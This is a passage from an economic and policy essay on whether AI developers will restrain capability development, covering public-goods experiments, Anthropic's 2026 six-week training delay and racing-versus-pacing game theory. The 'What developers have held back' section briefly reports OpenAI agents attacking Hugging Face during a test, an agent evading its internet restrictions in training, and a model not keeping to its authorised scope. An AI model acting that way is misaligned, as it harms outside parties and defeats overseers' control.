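In a threshold game such as Milinski's, cooperation can be in a player's own interest, so the same difference between giving and taking may not appear.

The evidence here is thinner, but it points in the same direction. *Public good provision and public bad prevention* reports a 1998 experiment in which players made a yes-or-no choice in each of 20 rounds. Some had to provide a public good and others had to prevent a public bad, with the same payoffs. The two groups behaved alike for about five rounds, but after that the players providing the good were more successful than those preventing the bad. The difference in description seems to have affected how players reacted to experience more than how they first approached the game.

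Cartwright and colleagues explain the gap with impulse balance theory, which assumes that players are drawn towards whatever choice would have paid better last time, and that behaviour settles down when the pulls in each direction balance. In a threshold game, players who did not contribute when the group was one contributor short feel a pull to contribute next time, while those whose contribution made no difference feel a pull to stop. The theory predicts more success in giving versions than in taking versions, and the results of their new experiment fit its predictions well.

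A threshold can also magnify a small difference in how often people cooperate. Suppose that a group of five succeeds if at least three cooperate, and that each does so independently. If each player cooperates at the rates from the American replication, 52% of the time when giving and 39% when taking, the group succeeds 54% of the time when giving but only 30% when taking. The effect is also large when success requires everyone to cooperate, as it may in AI. If five parties each cooperate 95% of the time, all five cooperate 77% of the time, but if each cooperates 90% of the time, that falls to 59%.

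These figures are only illustrations, since real players adjust to each other. But they suggest that a gap of a few percentage points could matter a great deal for an agreement that one defector can ruin, even though it would hardly matter in a game without a threshold.

### Forgone gains and out-of-pocket losses

There is good reason to expect the opposite result. In *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice*, Thaler (1980) argued that people give less weight to opportunity costs than to equal out-of-pocket costs. They experience a payment as a loss but a missed opportunity as a forgone gain, and losses feel worse than forgone gains of the same size. For example, someone may refuse to sell a concert ticket for €100 even though they would not have paid €100 to buy it.

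If people think about cooperation this way, restraint should be easier than giving. A player in the giving version gives up tokens they already have, while a player in the taking version just doesn't pick up new ones. Likewise, a developer might find it easier to forgo a billion dollars of future revenue than to pay out the same amount.

Some experiments support this. McCusker and Carnevale (1995) is one of the six studies that Wyszynski and Bauer cite as finding more cooperation in taking tasks than in giving tasks. It explained its results by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ramalingam and colleagues note that the participants believed they were playing with other people but were playing against a program. The study is therefore a useful test of how individuals weigh gains and losses, but a poorer guide to how groups behave when members respond to one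 another.

Wyszynski and Bauer's participants and the students in Nottingham did the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. Thaler could still be right, because each experiment measures the combined effect of all the differences between giving and taking. Players may well have felt the loss of a token more than a missed gain, while their weaker urge to reciprocate restraint had a larger effect on their choices.

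Laboratory games may also understate how much people dislike contributing their own money. The experimenter gives players tokens a few minutes before asking for contributions, so the tokens may not feel like the players' own money. If players had to contribute their own savings, giving might lose its advantage over refraining from taking.

An AI company may not see forgone capability as a missed gain. If it has already promised investors a new model and the revenue from it, it may see a delay as a loss. Thaler's argument implies that restraint is easier only for gains that people do not yet count on.

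### How much this says about AI developers

The evidence gives moderately strong reason to expect less voluntary cooperation from restraint than from giving when the payoffs are the same and nobody can punish defectors. In the Nottingham experiment and its American replication, the gap was 11 to 13 percentage points for a single decision. The finding on conditional cooperation looks more solid than the finding on cooperation itself, because it also appeared in the large Danish sample, where people gave and left nearly the same amounts. Punishment made a much larger difference than the choice between giving and taking. In the Nottingham taking version, it raised the average pool from 10.6 tokens to 43.1, while the two versions differed by about six tokens without punishment.

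It is much harder to say whether these results apply to companies and governments. The Nottingham students earned an average of £20.60 a session, and the online workers in the replication about $2.60. A single AI training run costs vastly more, and the people who decide on it answer to boards, shareholders or voters. Such organisations may care less about whether a rival has been kind. If so, they would have less of the goodwill that helps people cooperate in the giving version, and the difference between giving and taking would shrink.

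The experiments also deliberately hold payoffs equal, which removes positional value and the other differences between money and AI capability. They can show whether restraint is psychologically harder than giving, but a developer may find restraint harder for other reasons.

The starting point also differs. In the taking version of the game, the pool starts full, and a player who does nothing has cooperated. AI developers are already training more capable models, so a developer that carries on as before is defecting and has to cancel or postpone something to cooperate. If people give more credit for changing the status quo than for leaving it alone, they may see a pause as closer to a gift than to a decision not to take from a full pool. The extra difficulty people have with restraint in the laboratory might then be smaller for AI, or even absent.

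## What AI developers give up when they wait

A developer that postpones a model gives up several things at once, and few of them have a price, whereas a player who leaves a token in a game's shared pool knows what the token was worth. The developer loses the sales the model would have brought and the model's help in building the next one. It may also lose standing with investors and staff, and its home country may lose a military or intelligence advantage.

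The best source on what developers give up by waiting is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

### Sales

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. Muppidi and Hirsch report $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Auditors must examine the full-year accounts in an American prospectus but usually not the part-year accounts, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

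According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter. If Anthropic had skipped six months of releases, it would have lost less than that, since many customers would have stayed with the older models. The loss would have come from customers who left for a better rival, customers who never signed up, and the higher prices Anthropic could have charged for a better model.

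A developer can't easily recover these sales later, because a model's value fades quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Prices are falling too. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Unlike an oil company, which can leave a barrel in the ground and sell it next year, a developer that withholds a model for four months may find that free competitors have caught up with it.

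For a rough estimate, suppose that Anthropic's revenue keeps growing 45% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, that all the growth comes from better models, and that a six-week delay means revenue reaches each level six weeks later. A quarter has 13 weeks, so revenue on any later date is 1.45 to the power of −6/13 times what it would have been, or about 16% lower. In a quarter that would have brought in $24.4 billion, the loss is about $3.8 billion. At the second quarter's growth rate of 145%, revenue would be 34% lower. Both percentages are probably too high, because some growth comes from businesses finding new uses for existing models.

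Delaying a training run may raise revenue in the short run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that customers want more than Anthropic's chips can supply, and that the company runs all its work on one shared stock of computing power. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing, including $2.4 billion on serving customers and an estimated $5.9 billion or more on training, research and internal use. Each dollar spent on serving customers supported almost seven dollars of revenue. If postponing a training run frees chips, Anthropic can use them to serve customers who are already waiting, so it sells more of today's model but starts later on the next one.

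A long delay would be harder for Anthropic to afford, because it has promised to buy far more computing power than it can pay for at its present size. Muppidi and Hirsch report a tally of up to $807 billion in contracts, and the company must pay for those it can't cancel whether or not it uses the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would average $103 billion a year once delivered, while revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, so it can afford a six-week delay, but a pause of several years would probably force it to renegotiate those contracts.

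### Building the next model

AI developers also use new models in their own work. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. It also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates safety audits. In April, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at customer prices, rose above its spending on staff, excluding stock. Anthropic told investors that the computing power it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains", because each version of Claude helps build the next.

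Postponing one model may also postpone the ones after it. If it does, a developer that waits six weeks stays six weeks behind where it would have been, and those six weeks represent more lost progress as development speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025.

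Anthropic's figures for internal use show a far larger increase, with the value rising more than 250-fold between January and September. But they measure how much work Claude does, not how fast its successors improve. If progress has only doubled in speed, either most of the extra work adds little or something else is limiting the research, such as the time large experiments take.

Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company with that plan gives up more by delaying training than by withholding a finished model only from customers.

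### Investors, staff and the home state

Investors in a fast-growing company may punish it for slowing down. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

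Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay to the company's next training run, but the rise is poor evidence that Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting. A sceptical software developer points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so investors had already had five weeks to take it into account.

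Anthropic's investors have unusually little power to make it race its competitors. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and as a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission.

Restraint may help with recruiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but staff do sometimes leave because they see too little restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

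The military value of a model goes mostly to the developer's home state. NDTV Profit describes one incident from the prospectus, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 targets around the world and broke into a few of them. A state with better models than its rivals could presumably carry out more such attacks and defend itself better against them. A developer that considers only its own income will underweight this advantage, which may be nearly all its government cares about.

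A government may oppose the kind of slowdown that its companies would find easiest to accept, in which they all wait together. A company loses much less by waiting with its domestic rivals than by waiting alone, but its home country generally loses more when they all wait. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google carry on, the United States still has frontier models and loses little. If every American developer waits and Chinese developers don't, no American company falls behind another, but the country loses part of its lead. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week wait would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it.

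### What developers have held back

Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly to continue testing it and partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI set off the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the company's 2023 revenue as $41 million. That figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic gave up by waiting, because Claude might have attracted many of the people who signed up for ChatGPT if it had come first.

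Anthropic withheld a much more valuable product, Claude Mythos, in 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave a preview version only a limited release in April. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He measured the loss in time, and the value of a several-month lead depends on whether a company has enough chips to serve all its customers.

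OpenAI paused training after incidents involving its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 a swarm of these agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

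A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could hardly have sold it in that state to customers who needed an agent to follow instructions, so the income it gave up was what it could have earned from a model with the same abilities and better behaviour, which it did not yet have.

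OpenAI did not obviously lose its position because of these interruptions. Thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, was impressive. OpenAI might have gained even more without the two-week pause in August, but the pause evidently did not put its closest competitor ahead.

Anthropic's six-week delay differs from these cases because no incident prompted it. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic decided that it needed better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months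 apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

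Anthropic still had plenty to sell. Tech Trenches correctly notes that its current products arrived on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 released in September and two further models on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A delay in pretraining doesn't reduce sales until the new model would have reached customers, probably in 2027. These releases are therefore better evidence of when Anthropic's losses will come than of how large they will be.

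### Proposals to slow down together

Developers have asked for rules that would apply to their rivals too. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

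Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Developers could keep their positions relative to each other, but the industry as a whole would forgo the income that better models would have brought. The American lead would last only if Chinese developers also slowed down or the United States found another way to keep them behind. Amodei favours the second option as a safeguard. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and better protect American models against theft and copying.

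In November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for a law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. That is a long wait compared with a four-month lead over open models, but it would restrict only one use of the model, and the developer could presumably sell the model in the meantime if it met the safety requirements. Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety measures catch up, an approach he prefers to a cap on computing power.

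Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published their proposal for a rising limit on capability a few hours later. According to UA.News's summary, the first test for a developer would be whether people can see and understand what its model is doing. OpenAI also offered to publish perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a rough indicator of intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the numbers are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

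Both statements are much clearer about what everyone should do than about what either company would do alone. The same was true in September. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither he nor Musk named a model he would delay. Even this much agreement was legally risky. Financial Express reports that subscribers have sued four developers for allegedly conspiring to slow down.

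Some critics consider the proposals far too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland doubts that this would be anywhere near enough.

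### Refusals

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main promise to stop. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. The change reflects positional value, because a company with a long lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. Thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best models again by late October, after the release of Opus 5.5, so the delay in November is compatible with the weaker pledge. The delay is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did, since the prospectus he was reading already disclosed it.

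Google did not follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its staff had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of self-improvement. Google could release these models and still delay its next training run, but there is no sign that it has delayed one.

President Trump rejected the idea from the start. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) that he had dismissed calls for restrictions, and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He did sign an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei welcomed it as similar to his own first step. But it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

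The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks. Neither measure restricts the pace of development. A Chinese government considering Amodei's proposal would have to agree to a slowdown with a country that openly intends to stay ahead and keep withholding its best chips. Giving up capability is hardest for the party that is behind, because it would remain behind if everyone stopped.

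### Sacrifice, necessity or strategy

A company interested only in profit might have done some of the same things, so these episodes do not prove that developers will give up income for safety.

Security is the clearest example of how waiting can also serve a developer's commercial interests. Anthropic said that it delayed its training run mainly to improve its alignment and to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without paying to train it, so a developer has a good commercial reason to improve security before an expensive run. Withholding a finished model also prevents other laboratories from training their own models on its answers. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms, probably including laboratories that do this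 with Claude.

OpenAI had less choice. Its agents had attacked another company, and continuing as before would have risked lawsuits, stricter regulation and further attacks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

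A developer that delays a model to prevent a theft still loses six weeks, even if the precaution is prudent. A less patient company with the same commercial interests might have accepted the risk. Fear of theft alone is also a weak explanation for moving more than a hundred people away from capability work. The commercial benefits make the net sacrifice smaller than the delay suggests, but not necessarily zero.

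Other critics think the real aim is regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. After the November essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that rules for frontier developers favour those that can afford large legal teams, and let incumbents keep out newcomers. The critics' case grew somewhat stronger in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

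Amodei usually answers that the rules should spare smaller companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on those not working at the frontier. This protects companies that stay small, but Le Pogam's complaint is about companies that want to catch up, which would have to meet the requirements just as they became serious competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok has a different answer, reported by UA.News: industries usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate on AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Publicity makes capture harder, though a leaked draft shows that some of the work still happens in private.

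The charge of self-interest is stronger against some proposals than others. A company with $132 billion in reserve will barely notice the cost of audits and risk assessments, but a start-up may not be able to afford them. A waiting period mainly burdens whoever has the most powerful new model, and it gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's own delay puts no burden on its rivals. At most, the company could be using the delay to make its proposals more credible, but the delay is good evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic gives something up by waiting. A company can make a real sacrifice for a selfish reason, so doubts about Anthropic's motives do not establish how much it gave up.

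### The income nobody sees

To calculate that amount, we would need to know what Anthropic would have earned if it had not waited, which nobody can observe. Its actual sales are a poor substitute. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos, its best model, for most of the time, and by only 45% in the third, after the restriction had ended. This difference doesn't show that withholding Mythos increased growth, because other factors also affected sales. Customers were adopting older models quickly in the spring, rivals released strong models in the summer, and a shortage of chips limited sales throughout. We can't determine from the revenue figures how large the effect of withholding Mythos was, or even whether it was noticeable.

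Anthropic knows more than anyone else about what it gave up by delaying, since it has internal forecasts and the original schedule. But it benefits from making the loss look small to investors who worry about growth, and large to legislators and recruits who want proof of its commitment to safety. Tech Trenches emphasizes that the same delay appeared as a risk in the prospectus and as an act of leadership in Amodei's essay. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date.

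Embedded evaluators could check that date and the reasons for changing it, but not the sales that would have followed, the research the new model would have sped up, or whether a rival would have responded by moving faster. Even Anthropic has to guess at those, and it will know less about the model it postponed than about Mythos, which it had finished and could test.

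## When defecting pays and when fear of disaster prevents it

We can't observe what a developer would have earned by going faster, but we can work out what it would want to do under different assumptions. The argument that AI restraint invites defection more than contributing money does rests on four premises: more capability is valuable to whoever has it, it is worth more while rivals hold back, a developer that restrains itself alone loses position as well as income, and the danger threatens everyone, so staying out of the race doesn't protect anyone.

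If all this is true, each developer may do better by advancing whatever the others do, even though they would all prefer that everyone waited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoners' dilemma between two actors, but objects that racers overestimate what they would win and make their opponents more likely to race. Both objections matter, but even someone who accepts that capability is very valuable can doubt that advancing is always the better choice.

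### What a lead is worth

Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a firm's profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is the firm's own capability and *B* is its rival's. Suppose the weights α and β are 2 and 1. Both firms start at zero capability, so each earns 1. Each can wait or raise its capability by 0.5. The table shows what one firm earns for each combination of choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival advances |
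|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 1 | 0.61 |
| Firm advances | 2.72 | 1.65 |

The firm gains 1.72 by advancing if its rival waits and 1.04 if its rival also advances. The second premise is therefore true here, as it is for a cartel member, who gets the best price for extra output while the others restrict theirs. In Milinski's game, by contrast, a player who withholds €20 saves €20 whatever the others do.

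Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a single commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With two laboratories, moving a year ahead while the rival waits raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 50% to about 71%. If the rival has already moved a year ahead, catching up raises the chance from about 29% to 50%. The gain is about 21 percentage points whether or not the rival has moved.

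The temptation argument doesn't require the second premise, only for advancing to be the better choice whatever the rival does. The bigger problem with using the table to illustrate temptation is that the firms earn 1.65 each if they both advance and only 1 each if they both wait, so neither has any reason to regret the race. Restraint makes sense for them only if advancing might cause a disaster.

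### Adding the danger

Suppose a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits happens with some probability if either firm advances. Suppose also that the danger comes from the most capable system, so it is the same whether one firm advances or both do. Average profits are then as follows.

| Chance of disaster | Both wait | Both advance | Advance alone | Wait alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.32 | 2.17 | 0.49 |
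| 50% | 1 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

At 20%, both firms would rather advance together than wait together, so they have no dilemma, though the public may object. At 50%, they have a prisoners' dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone waited, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

At 70%, a firm whose rival waits is better off waiting too, because advancing alone would bring it 0.82 on average instead of 1. If the rival advances, the firm is better off advancing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Like Milinski's game at 90% risk, it has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad.

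As the danger rises, the game changes type at 39%, which creates the temptation problem, and again at 63%, which removes it. These thresholds are high because the disaster costs the firms only their profits. If it also did them harm worth nine times their current profit, the thresholds would fall to 6% and 15%.

### Losing position

If a firm waits while its rival advances, its profit falls from 1 to 0.61, whereas a player who pays into a shared pot suffers no such loss when the others keep their money.

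Gan tries to separate this competition for position from other reasons to hurry. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Laboratories hurry because they prefer rewards sooner, because they ignore the losses their speed may cause rivals, and because arriving early improves their chance of winning the prize.

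If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept another month of delay as long as it lowered the accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points. When they compete, they stop slowing down once another month of delay lowers it by less than 8.3 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 points, and disregard for rivals' losses accounts for only 0.5.

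| What drives each laboratory | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and disregard for rivals' losses | 50% | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Disregard for rivals' losses only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The two motives reinforce each other. Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if that is done first, but only 39% if the laboratories already take full account of the hazard they create. Gan averages the two orders to get 65%.

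None of these figures was measured. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and the 7.5 points are the amount needed to explain that share. The model still shows why position matters, because impatience and disregard for others alone would not make laboratories go nearly as fast.

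It also implies that if all laboratories immediately published every capability finding, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals would read it too.

Waiting can even have advantages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early when the first mover has an advantage, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiment. A developer that expects to copy the leader cheaply loses less of its competitive position by holding back.

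### When a shared danger stops deterring

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a disaster that would hit everyone gives developers no reason to stop once a race is under way. If a rival is going to deploy its system anyway, a developer faces the same disaster whether or not it deploys its own. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the prize for being first. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

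The same cancellation appears in the example above. If the rival advances, a chance of disaster reduces the payoffs of 1.65 and 0.61 by the same proportion, so advancing is always better. But if the rival waits, waiting avoids the danger altogether, so the risk reduces only the payoff from advancing.

Tan's result therefore depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate regardless. He contrasts his model with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. A shared danger does not itself give developers a reason to race, but it cannot deter a developer that is sure others will go ahead.

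Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything, and predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race because they leave the prize intact. OpenAI's pauses after its agents' attacks in 2026 are modest evidence against that prediction, though the pauses were short. In practice, developers make a series of decisions rather than just one, and can respond to what their rivals do along the way.

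### When rivals can see and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper that uses the profit formula above, models such a sequence of decisions. The two firms can change speed at any moment. The safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between a pause (zero) and full speed (one).

Disaster can strike once the leading firm is above the threshold. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may jump when the firm crosses the threshold and may grow as the firm moves further above it. The firms also discount future profits, valuing them less the later they come.

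Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, tied firms race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed *g*. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait.

To compare different kinds of risk, they convert a hazard that grows along the way into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive. Two cutoffs separate three regimes, as follows for α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2:

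| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and the firms never settle into permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to (1 − *g*)α = 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

Firms that race together advance half a unit faster than firms that keep to the threshold, and each shared unit of capability raises log profit by α − β, which equals 1. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate of profit, and this is the lower cutoff. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing.

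The upper cutoff concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival committed to racing. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but its profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, or 1. If the hazard is higher than that, the brief slowdown is worth it, so always racing is no longer the best plan.

Over one unit of time, hazards of 0.5 and 1 amount to disaster probabilities of 39% and 63%. These are the same dividing lines as in the one-off example, where advancing also meant going half a unit further. Between these lines, the one-off game is a prisoners' dilemma, because a firm can earn 2.72 while its rival stands still. When firms watch each other in the same range, a defector's rival speeds up at once, so the defector never earns that large solo profit. It has no reason to defect, because that would only start a race, which it likes less than pacing.

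A firm may race even when both it and its rival dislike racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is exactly on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. The leader races from the start because that raises its expected payoff to 0.3448.

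The difference is only 1.5%. By the same formulas, the leader would get about 0.370 if the rival joined it in pacing after catching up. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will do so. Milinski's players needed much more confidence, 56%. The leader needs less because it avoids the danger while it waits and can resume racing as soon as it learns whether the rival will reciprocate. A less favourable starting point would raise the required confidence.

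If firms start too far above the threshold, an agreement to slow down may come too late to be in their interest. With a constant hazard of 0.75, tied firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.08 units of time. If catching up takes longer, waiting brings too much danger and too little growth, and the firms race even under the pacing plan.

### The assumptions behind the result

The example's parameters are extreme. If a unit of time is a year, a firm that races while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by more than seven in a year, and the discount rate means it values profit a year from now at only 5% of profit today. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how much danger would stop a real firm. Halving both α and β would halve both cutoffs, so the example still supports the argument that valuable capability makes defection tempting,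 in the sense that it takes more danger to offset faster-growing profits.

Positional value reduces what firms give up in a joint slowdown and lets them sustain one at lower levels of risk. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the upper one stays at 1. So when rivals can respond, the third premise of the temptation argument can support restraint as well as defection. But racing is also still an equilibrium, and firms that end up racing gain less for the same danger.

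Several assumptions favour cooperation. The two firms know the hazard and agree about it, and neither can win so decisively that further competition becomes pointless. The follower's systems add no danger of their own, so the leader can safely let it catch up. A third firm, or a government that thought the risks were exaggerated, could undermine this cooperation.

Other assumptions make pacing harder to sustain. In the model, firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society. Safety in the model also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If a slowdown released researchers and chips for safety work, as Anthropic's did in November, each month of waiting would achieve more.

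### Finding out too late

The most important assumption is that rivals see each other's progress immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag, a model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, and a defector keeps any lead it builds before its rival finds out.

Pacing cannot work below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, but is possible above the upper cutoff with any lag. Between the two, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. If one unit is a year, those lags are about one, three and seven months.

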